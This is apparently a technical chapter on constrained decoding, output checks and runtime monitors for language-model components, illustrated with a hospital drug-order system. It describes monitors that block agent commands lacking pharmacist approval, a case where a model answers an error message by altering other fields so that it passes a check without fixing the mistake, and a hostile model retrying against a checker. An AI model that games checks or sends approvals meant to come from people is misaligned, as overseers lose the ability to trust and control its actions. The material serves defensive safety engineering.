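When a schema is very large, models can fail to produce even the correct format. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 35 PDF documents, each with a schema to fill in. On financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, no model produced a valid record. In another of the five document types, 90% of the records were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The amount of output mattered more than the length of the document. The models did best on credit agreements, which are well over 100 pages long but have a schema of only 13 fields.

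Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so error rates today are probably lower. A four-field drug order is also easier than most of the tested tasks. But the share of valid records is still a poor guide to the share of correct ones.

### How masking changes the content

A constraint can cause an error. Suppose the component in the illustration has reached `interval_h`, where the grammar permits only a whole number. In this simplified version, the model has interpreted the note correctly but usually expresses the interval in words. Its next token is `4` with probability 0.9, nearly always as the start of "4 times a day", and `6` with probability 0.1. The probability that the model then ends the number there, as the grammar requires, is 0.01 after `4` and 1 after `6`.

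If we let the model write freely and keep only the valid results, few of them contain a 4:

P(4 and valid) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
P(6 and valid) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
P(4 | valid) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08

Masking, by contrast, usually gives the wrong interval. Both digits can begin a valid number, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged and the model writes `4` nine times out of ten. The mask blocks " times a day" only after the `4` is written, so the model has to end the number there. The record now has an interval of 4 hours, although the model was about to write "4 times a day", which means every 6 hours and would have been correct.

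Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for this distortion. They use the term feasible mass, α, for the total probability of the permitted tokens, by which masking divides at each step. A complete valid string y therefore gets the probability

P_mask(y | x) = P(y | x) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

In the toy case, α is 1 at the first step and 0.01 after `4`, so masking raises the probability of the string with a 4 from 0.009 to 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9. Keeping only valid outputs, without masking, would divide every valid string's probability by the same number, here 0.109, and leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Masking therefore favours strings that pass through a step where nearly all the probability was on forbidden tokens.

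### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for the undistorted distribution. It weights each candidate token v, after the tokens w, by the chance that the model would go on to finish validly without help:

P_aligned(v | w) = P(v | w) · F(w v) / Σ_v′ P(v′ | w) · F(w v′)

Here F(w v) is the probability that the model ends with a valid string if it continues without constraints from that point. Ordinary masking treats F as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the toy case, F is 0.01 after `4` and 1 after `6`, which gives `4` its correct probability of 8%.

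F is a sum over all possible continuations, so computing it exactly is intractable, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax*. Practical methods therefore approximate it. Some learn from earlier samples which beginnings tend to lead to invalid text. Others generate several partial outputs in parallel and reweight them as they grow.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested two sampling methods of this kind on Llama 3.2 1B. Both generated about ten times as much text as ordinary masking and also scored candidates on how well they matched the input. The methods raised the score for finding names in news text from 43.4 out of 100 to 51.1 and 57.8, but the score for translating English into written sign-language notation fell from 33.9 to 30.2 and 23.6.

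A simple exact method is to let the model write freely and throw away outputs until one is valid. In the toy case, this would take about nine attempts per record. If a model nearly always writes valid records without the mask, it takes hardly more than one attempt, and the mask isn't worth its risks. But even an exact method only restores the model's own distribution over valid records, so if the model has misread the note, the record will still be wrong.

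### What happens when a schema is enforced

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 generated problems with known answers, such as short sums and puzzles about who holds a key. When the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, 61.5% of the outputs satisfied the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. When a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer, all of the outputs satisfied the schema, but only 11.0% contained the right answer.

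If we count only the answers that other software could have used, the difference nearly disappears (12.0% against 11.0%), because many of the right answers without the mask were in malformed or unsuitable JSON. Valid records with wrong answers rose from 49.5% of outputs to 88.9%. This change in the kind of error matters more for a safety-critical system, since a parser catches only broken records.

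Ray also had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid both times, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only error was the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting, with the date, time and topic all correct.

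Most of these comparisons leave out a third case, in which the prompt doesn't mention a format. Three studies include it, and they disagree about whether the harm comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse on competition mathematics. For six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28. The largest model scored 76.0% in free text, 70.8% when asked for JSON and 47.6% when a mask also enforced it.

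*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that how much accuracy drops when a format is enforced depends heavily on the model. On 200 school mathematics problems, a mask enforcing JSON output lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% for Qwen3 8B and from 80.5% to 55.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Chavan ran five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a search function. Masking with XGrammar made all outputs valid and improved content accuracy for four of the five models; the fifth was already perfect. For Llama 3.2 1B, content accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986.

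The table shows some of these results. The studies score answers differently, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Study | Task | Model | Correct, format only requested | Correct, format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Calendar entries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 43.6% |
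| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | School mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | School mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mathematics, science, logic | Average of six, 3B to 32B | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Li | Restaurant orders | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% |
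| Chavan | 14 short tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |

### Why the results disagree

Enforcing an output format can make correct but badly formatted answers usable, but it can also introduce errors into answers that would otherwise have been right. Whether it increases the number of usable correct records depends on which group is larger.

Chavan's gains seem to come almost entirely from correcting outputs that would have violated the schema. Without the mask, 3 of Llama 1B's 14 outputs violated it, and the mask raised the model's score from 0.771 to 0.986, a gain of almost exactly three tasks. On the receipt, two other models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and the mask made them write numbers. The mask did not correct misunderstandings of the task. One task required a search and then an email, but Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, which the schema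 allowed. With the mask, Llama 1B produced both calls and got full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Tool calls can also be valid without being correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3 8B by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote only valid calls, and the schema changed nothing for them.

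The best explanation for the spoiled answers is that some schemas give the model no place to write out its reasoning. A language model works through a problem by writing out the steps, and a schema whose only field is `answer` makes it answer before writing any. Reddy and colleagues used such a schema. When asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, a constrained model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The schemas that Lee and colleagues used put a reasoning field before the answer, which probably explains why their masks did so little harm. In a small additional test by Ray, adding a field for a short rationale raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%.

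*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much a required output format can reduce accuracy. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, and 51% when its output had to be valid JSON but needed no particular fields. When the interface forced it to submit its answer as a function call, it wrote only the call's arguments and solved 10%.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss in their test mainly to distortion by masking. But their mask both removed the reasoning and distorted the probabilities, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Ray's calendar result is evidence that missing reasoning isn't the only cause. In both versions of that test, the model was told to output only the record, and the request stated the duration, so there was little to reason about. It is unclear why the mask made the durations wrong, and the result comes from a single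 small model.

Model size only partly explains how much a model's performance drops when its output must follow a format. The two models with 8 billion parameters in *Inference for Reasoning Models* lost 1.2 and 25.3 points under the same schema. In Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored about 89% on hard mathematics in free text. When the prompt asked for JSON, Sonnet scored 88.7% and Haiku scored 52.5%.

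Fan thinks formatting uses up capacity that a model near its limit needs for the problem. However, Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5, also on mathematics. Fan's schema was much heavier, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and the token limit cut off many of Haiku's answers. The schema and the token limit are therefore more likely causes than the model, at least for Haiku. But GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget.

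The type of task also matters. Most of the large losses are on problems that take several steps. When the answer is already in the text, enforcement usually has little effect, from −0.7 to +3.3 points for the three models Singh and colleagues tested and from −1.7 to +4.3 for Li's four. The drug order is mostly this kind of extraction, but some notes require a calculation, such as when the clinician writes "four times a day" or gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. Simple extraction can also suffer, as the severe loss on the calendar task shows. A developer therefore has to compare accuracy with and without the mask on the actual model, schema and notes.

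### Reasoning first and constraining late

If much of the lost accuracy comes from a lack of room to reason, the model should solve the problem before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues prompted their six open models to answer in free text, without mentioning a format, then had them convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy over writing the structured answer directly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 2, but it used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

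Fan got a similar result by asking for the reasoning first and then the JSON in the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

Sometimes ordinary code can do the conversion. In Ray's calendar test, the model's unconstrained records were already valid, and a program that repackaged them kept their 91.5% accuracy. For such a model, it's safer to check the output against the schema after generation than to use the schema to mask tokens during generation.

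In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Reddy and colleagues propose, the model first writes an unconstrained draft. It then writes the record under the mask, with both the original input and the draft as context. In the illustration, the draft might end with "so the interval is 6 hours". The model then gives a high probability to the digit `6` and to the brackets and field names that the schema requires, so the feasible mass is close to 1 and the mask distorts the model's distribution very little. If the system generates several drafts, it can keep the record with the highest total log α, which is the one that the mask changed least.

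Compared with ordinary masking, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. On competition mathematics, the larger model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, far below the 76.0% it reached in free text. The mask still guarantees the format, but nothing guarantees that the record agrees with the draft or that the draft is right.

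### Training under the grammar

The remedies above require extra text for every output. Tuccio and colleagues' GrammarRL instead uses additional training to bring the model's preferred outputs closer to what the grammar permits.

For each training input x, the model writes three random outputs under the grammar. A fourth comes from beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs at every step instead of just one. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output y:

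r(x, y) = (1 − λ) · R_direct / σ_direct + λ · R_reverse / σ_reverse

R_direct is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input, without any mask. It is low for valid outputs to which the original model assigns low probability, like the 4 in the toy example. R_reverse is the average log-probability of the input given the output, and is low for outputs that have lost information. In the same example, the words "every 6 hours" should be harder to reconstruct from a record with an interval of 4. The two σ values put the scores on the same scale, and λ is normally 0.5. Training then raises the probability of outputs that score better than others for the same input. It needs example inputs but no correct answers.

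Tuccio and colleagues tested this method on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It scored 9.8 points higher than ordinary masking on average and added no overhead in use. Both scores were necessary. When the task was finding names in news text, training the largest model on R_reverse alone lowered its task score from 75.2 to 59.7, while training it on both raised the task score to 78.7.

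Finding names is also the task closest to reading a drug order, and a simpler method did better on it. Beam search with the untrained model scored 85.7, though it required about three times as much generation. The trained model also has to be retrained and retested whenever the grammar changes.

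## Checking outputs against safety rules, and what happens when a check fails

A program can test a language model's finished record before anything acts on it. This matters because neither a grammar nor extra training can stop the model from writing a plausible but wrong dose. How much safety the tests add depends on which errors they catch and what the system does with a record that fails.

### Assertions about a finished record

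In the drug-order illustration, the clinician wrote "paracetamol 1 g by mouth every 6 hours, maximum 4 g in 24 hours". Suppose the hospital's programmers write four assertions:

- The dose lies in a plausible range for any tablet: 1 ≤ dose_mg ≤ 5000.
- The fields agree with each other: dose_mg × 24 / interval_h ≤ max_daily_mg.
- The record agrees with the hospital's drug table, which allows an adult at most 1000 mg of paracetamol per dose and 4000 mg a day.
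- The record agrees with its source: each number matches the clinician's note after conversion of units.

| Record (dose, interval, daily maximum) | Range | Fields | Drug table | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg, 6 h, 4000 mg (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 1000 mg, 4 h, 4000 mg | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 10,000 mg, 6 h, 40,000 mg | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 2000 mg, 12 h, 4000 mg | pass | pass | fail | fail |
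| 500 mg, 6 h, 4000 mg | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The fields assertion rejects the 4-hour interval because 1000 × 6 = 6000 exceeds 4000. It accepts the record with an extra zero in two places because 40,000 mg a day does not exceed a maximum of 40,000. The last record's 500 mg every 6 hours is an ordinary order for paracetamol, so the error can't be detected from facts about the drug, and the patient gets half the intended pain relief.

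Only the comparison with the note rejects all four wrong records, but it is the hardest to program because it requires reading the dose from free text, the task the hospital gave to the language model. The comparison would also pass a faithful copy of the clinician's mistake. If the clinician had written 10 g instead of 1 g, only the other three assertions would catch it.

Adding exceptions to a rule weakens it. The fields assertion wrongly rejects some as-needed orders. A new field, `as_needed`, could fix this by switching off the daily-total rule for those orders, but the model fills in that field too, so a wrong value could disable the check.

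### Rule checks in a working pharmacy

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, tried rules of this kind at Amazon Pharmacy. Their system, MEDIC, turns a prescriber's instructions into standard directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra details, and ordinary code assembles them. The code makes no suggestion if any of five rules fails:

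- no component conflicts with the drug table;
- no component has more than one value;
- a dose comes with a verb;
- the frequency is present;
- a tablet or capsule has a dose.

On 1,200 past prescriptions, the rules blocked about 20% of suggestions, a figure that Pais and colleagues rounded to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality. They also compared MEDIC with a larger model that was trained on 1.5 million directions and had no such rules. They counted near-misses, which are errors that a pharmacist would have to send back for correction. The larger model produced 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC over all the prescriptions, but only 0.58 times as many where MEDIC's rules allowed a suggestion.

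Those two ratios imply that roughly 60% of the larger model's errors (0.93 out of 1.51) fell among the blocked prescriptions. The rules worked mainly by blocking the hard cases, and the larger model with the same rules would probably have outperformed both systems. The comparison also seems to count a blocked prescription as free of error, although a technician must then type the direction and can get it wrong.

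In live use, near-misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the pharmacy may explain part of the fall. A second function compared what technicians typed with what the prescriber wrote. It flagged 95.1% of known past errors, but Pais and colleagues say it performed differently in production and do not give a figure.

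The language models in that study are long out of date, but later research has kept the combination of automatic screening and human review. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied it in 16 clinical specialties. According to the summary in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, model screening combined with physician review detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

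### Rules about sequences of commands

Some rules concern the order of events. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of two runs that end in the same answer, although the model searched for evidence and read it before answering in only one of them. A check on the final answer alone would give the same result for both runs.

Suppose that the component in the illustration can also operate a dispensing cabinet. The hospital requires a pharmacist to approve an order after every change and before the cabinet dispenses anything. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule is

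G( edit → ( ¬dispense W approve ) )

G means "at every step". The part in brackets means that no `dispense` command may come before the next `approve` command, even if approval never comes. A program can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, the same device that checks a regular grammar. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this for the tool calls of language-model agents. The automaton then serves as a runtime monitor, which follows the commands as they arrive and blocks any that would break the rule.

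| Step | Command | State of the monitor afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit (1000 mg every 6 hours) | approval needed | allow |
| 2 | approve | approved | allow |
| 3 | dispense | approved | allow |
| 4 | edit (now every 4 hours) | approval needed | allow |
| 5 | dispense | approval needed | block |

The commands at steps 3 and 5 are identical, and the monitor distinguishes them by the one fact it has stored. The `approve` command has to come from the pharmacist's own login, because if the model could send it, the rule would be as useless as the confirmation codes were in the drone trials.

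A monitor can't enforce every rule in this way. For example, a rule might require that each dispensed dose eventually appear in the patient's chart. A missing entry never counts as a definite violation during the shift, because someone could still add it. Xiao and colleagues' monitor leaves such a rule pending and records a failure only if the session ends without the entry. If the rule sets a deadline, such as 30 minutes, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the deadline passes. Rules about rates are harder to express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that basic temporal logic has no arithmetic, so a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window needs a more expressive language.

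Xiao and colleagues write their rules as assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption is what the environment must provide, such as valid data from the approval service, and the guarantee is what the agent must do while the assumption holds. Their monitor blocks the command if either one permanently fails and records which one failed, so engineers know whether to repair the agent or the service.

Monitors of this kind check a command in far less time than a language model takes to generate it. In simulated medical-evacuation missions, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured check times of about 1.4 microseconds for a command that needed only a table lookup and somewhat more for one that needed a route calculation.

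### Checking whether an action is permissible

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a dangerous recommendation. A model may recognize that a chemical reactor has lost cooling, then propose a step that relies on a flow sensor known to be suspect, or one that only a human operator may take. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing industrial advice by the action it recommends rather than by its explanation.

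The model's answer becomes an action record, with fields for the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, the model's authority and the way back if the action fails. A program then runs five tests against a profile of the plant. It checks that

- the record is complete and valid;
- the evidence is current and trustworthy;
- the record addresses the relevant hazard;
- the procedures and the model's authority permit the action;
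- the predicted physical consequences stay within limits over a fixed period.

A record that fails any test gets no score. *ADMITBench* ranks the acceptable actions by a weighted score in which permissibility counts for 20%. If the program used only this weighted score, an otherwise perfect action that the model had no authority to take could still score 0.80.

Holding, verifying and escalating to a person all count as valid actions, so a model doesn't lose marks for declining to act on bad data. But the last test limits dangerous delay, so a model can also fail by waiting too long.

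The August 2026 release of *ADMITBench* covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues wrote both plant profiles. They claim no safety guarantee and report no results for any language model. So far, *ADMITBench* provides a detailed way to specify the checks but no evidence of how often models pass them.

### Retry, or hand over to a fallback

When a check fails, the simplest response is to call the model again. Several tools do this with a layer modelled on design by contract, a software method associated with Bertrand Meyer. In this method, each piece of a program has a precondition P, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold afterward. Computer scientists write this as {P} C {Q}, where C is the code. When C is a call to a language model, nobody can prove Q in advance, so the layer must test it after every call.

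Leoveanu-Condrei built such a layer in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025). If an output fails, the layer adds the error message to the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The message helps the model fix a mistake, but the model can also use it to pass the check without fixing the mistake. Suppose the drug-order component receives the error "the daily total of 6000 mg exceeds the maximum of 4000 mg". It can correct the interval to 6 hours, but it can also raise the maximum to 6000 mg or cut the dose to 500 mg. The fields assertion accepts all three changes. A check against the drug table would catch the raised maximum but not the lower dose.

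When the attempts run out, Leoveanu-Condrei's layer may return a safe default value or the raw, unchecked output, so that a failed contract never stops the system. That may suit a chatbot, but it is wrong for a drug order, where an unchecked record should never go further. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes a stricter design that retries or abstains.

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, an untrusted component loses control of the system when a check fails. A trusted decision module lets the component run the system until the system gets close to the edge of its safe region, then switches to a simple, verified fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a second copy of the same component would not work as the fallback because both copies would share any design fault. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have used the pattern in flight control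 and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as the last layer of protection for systems that cannot be fully verified in advance.

The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is flying towards a wall and cannot turn, and the decision module runs every half second, the drone covers another 5 metres between checks, so the module must brake whenever the wall is less than 15 metres away. At 8 metres the drone has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback's code and also show that the fallback works from every state in which the module might switch to it.

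Some situations have no safe fallback to begin with. A paracetamol order can wait while a pharmacist reads the note, but delaying adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction may kill the patient, so the hospital needs a prepared alternative to "reject and wait", such as a standard emergency dose. Software agents have a related problem, since no fallback can unsend an email and no equation like the one for braking distance shows when it is too late to intervene. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety designs to language-model agents as an open question.

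### How many wrong outputs get through

Suppose that 5% of the component's records are wrong, that the checker misses 20% of the wrong ones, and that it also rejects 10% of the good ones. One attempt then has three possible outcomes:

wrong and accepted: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010
right and accepted: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855
rejected: 1 − 0.010 − 0.855 = 0.135

The system delivers a wrong record in 1.0% of requests and sends 13.5% to the pharmacist. At 60 orders an hour, the pharmacist gets about 8 of them. If each takes ten minutes, one pharmacist can't keep up, and a developer will be tempted to let the model try again.

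If the system retries until the checker accepts something, and each attempt is independent of the others, the share of wrong deliveries becomes

0.010 / (0.010 + 0.855) ≈ 0.0116

or 1.16%. The accepted records are no less reliable than before, since 1.16% of them were wrong with a single attempt too. But the system now accepts a record for every request, including those that the pharmacist would have handled.

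This looks like a good tradeoff, because errors rise only slightly and the pharmacist has no work to do, but it depends entirely on errors being independent from one attempt to the next. If the model instead misreads the same 5% of notes on every attempt, in varying ways, and reads all the others correctly, retries give very different results. A test with one attempt per note can't distinguish the two cases, because their first-attempt results are the same.

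| Attempts allowed | Wrong deliveries, independent errors | Wrong deliveries, same notes always misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.16% | 4.5% |
| no limit | 1.16% | 5.0% |

On a note that the model always misreads, every retry is another chance for a wrong record to slip through. With no limit one always does, and the checker might as well not exist. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the general formula. If every candidate is unsafe and the checker independently accepts each one with probability α, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

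1 − (1 − α)^k

Even a checker that misses 5% of unsafe candidates lets at least one through 40% of the time after 10 unsafe attempts, and 92% of the time after 50. If the model repeats exactly the same wrong record and the checker is deterministic, retries make no difference.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming tasks, where models retried until their code passed a set of tests. Some wrong programs passed, which limited the final accuracy no matter how many attempts the models made. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For drug orders, one retry after a formatting error seems defensible, but a record that fails a dose rule should go to the pharmacist without a retry.

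### When the checker shares the model's mistake

The 20% miss rate is also suspect, because a tester measured it with planted errors, which may not resemble the errors this model makes. If the checker relies on the same misreading as the model, it can miss all of the model's errors, and then 5% of the records the system delivers on the first attempt are wrong.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a pipeline that compared two catalogues of objects in space and counted how often they disagreed about whether an object was still in orbit. Two programs computed the count separately, one in Python from the source files and one by querying a database, and both got 932. After two rounds of correction, the count was 220. Both programs had imported the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit", including the code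 for a spacecraft that had docked with another.

People wrote that pipeline. Rovai then gave the faulty program to three Claude models and asked for another way to compute the count, in most trials explicitly an independent one. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned 932. Forbidding shared code barely helped, and 29 of 30 attempts still gave 932 when the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. Only one attempt would have exposed the fault, because the model stopped and listed the codes it could not classify. This was one task with one family of models, so the results don't establish a general error rate. But a developer who asks a model for both an output and its checker should expect the same misunderstanding in both.

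In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that versions of a program written separately by human programmers also failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested for the same problem with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model.

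In the illustration, a drug table that pharmacists compiled from the manufacturers' information is a better check than a second model's opinion, because it draws on different evidence. The table may contain mistakes, but probably not the same ones the model makes when it reads a note.

### Combining checks into one safety argument

A system with several checks still needs a single claim about the whole. Xiaofei Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to each dataset and model and combining them by fixed rules. Each claim carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it describes, so evidence about an old model can't be applied to a new one unnoticed. The fingerprints seem useful for any system whose models change often.

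The combination rules are weaker. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a voting ensemble, and the rule assigns it the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative value. But if the ensemble is right only when both models are, its score could be as low as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, because the two could fail on entirely different inputs. Another rule averages the accuracy of 8,000 old documents (0.95) and 2,000 new ones (0.80), weighted by document count, to get 0.92. If half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 0.875.

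Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reason with probabilities instead. They divide the safety of an agent, such as a robot that visits patients, into three layers. The plan must follow the instructions and policies, the surroundings must be ones in which the robot may operate, and each movement must stay within physical limits. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and the system is safe only if all three hold. If they hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

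P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works with a probability of 0.99, the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.97, whether or not the layers fail independently. Another of the paper's formulas is meant to tighten this bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but as printed it can overstate the system's safety. Suppose a fault in a shared language model makes all three layers fail at once 1% of the time, and there are no other failures. The three pairs add 0.03, so the formula gives a probability of 1.00, while the true value is 0.99. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound.

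Bensalem and colleagues argue that correlated failures only make such bounds too cautious. This holds for the simple bound, because each of their layers guards against a different hazard, and when a shared fault makes several layers fail together, fewer occasions have any failure. It doesn't hold for checks that back each other up. If three checkers each miss 1% of wrong drug orders, one wrong order in a million gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in a hundred does when they miss the same orders.

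The larger obstacle is estimating the numbers that go into these formulas. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so ordinary sampling statistics don't apply, and a new model version requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Wan and colleagues avoid having to estimate anything about the language model. Their checker computes a set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal, and uses nothing that the model supplies. The system carries out a proposal from the set and otherwise switches to the fallback, and the model has no other route to the machinery. Over T steps,

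P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t is the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η is the probability that the safety case for the fallback fails. With a thousand steps at one in a million each, and η at one in ten thousand, the total is at most 0.0011. The bound holds for any model, even a hostile one that retries without limit, because retries don't change what is in the set.

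The drug table in the illustration can supply such a set, but the fields assertion can't, because it compares the model's dose with the model's own maximum. The guarantee covers only what the set encodes, so a 10 g dose would not reach the patient, but 500 mg in place of 1 g still could.

If the rules themselves are exact, all the remaining risk lies in what the checker knows about the situation, and Wan and colleagues prove a limit on that too. Take two patients, one healthy and one with liver disease so severe that the normal dose is dangerous, whose charts look almost the same. Let δ measure how far the charts differ statistically, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let β be the share of healthy patients whose order the checker may refuse, and α the risk it must then accept of permitting the dangerous dose. Then

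α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the hospital wants the checker to approve at least 80% of healthy patients' orders, the checker will permit the dangerous dose for at least 70% of patients with liver disease. A better language model would not lower that minimum, but a blood test would, because it increases δ.

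## Proving properties of generated code and commands

The checks described so far test one finished record or command at a time. A program written by a language model will later run on inputs that nobody has seen, and a few test runs are weak evidence of how it will behave on them. But fixed rules determine what the computer does at each statement of a program, so "this function never divides by zero" is a mathematical claim that someone can prove for every input at once. Prose instructions such as "reduce the dose if the kidneys are weak" have no such rules, and two doctors can disagree about what counts as weak.

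Suppose the hospital in the illustration asks a language model to write a small function that calculates how many doses fit within a patient's daily maximum. If the dose and the maximum are both 64-bit whole numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. That is too many to test, but a proof of a few lines can cover them all.

### Enforcing type rules during generation

Grammar masks guarantee that a program is well formed, but a well-formed program can still fail to compile because of type errors. A type is a category of values, such as numbers or text, and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors.

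A context-free grammar can't express type rules, because whether a variable can be used in a given place depends on how the program declared it. Mündler and colleagues therefore use a checker that tracks declared names and their types as the model generates code. It allows a token only if some continuation leads to a well-typed program.

In the main example, the model has declared `num` as a number and written `parseInt(num`. Because `parseInt` requires text, the argument still has the wrong type.

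| Next piece of code | Grammar mask | Type rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | blocked | no variable called `number` exists |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | passes a number where text is required |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | turns the number into text |

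Without type rules, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)` and the program did not compile. The checker finds the valid option by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to the required type, "text". If the graph had no such path, the checker would have blocked `num`.

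This more than halved compilation errors when models of 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% on those tasks, but by 37% when the models repaired code that did not compile. Well-typed code can still compute the wrong result. For example, TypeScript would let a program add a dose in milligrams to a dose in grams, because both are numbers.

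### Asking a solver about an unfinished program

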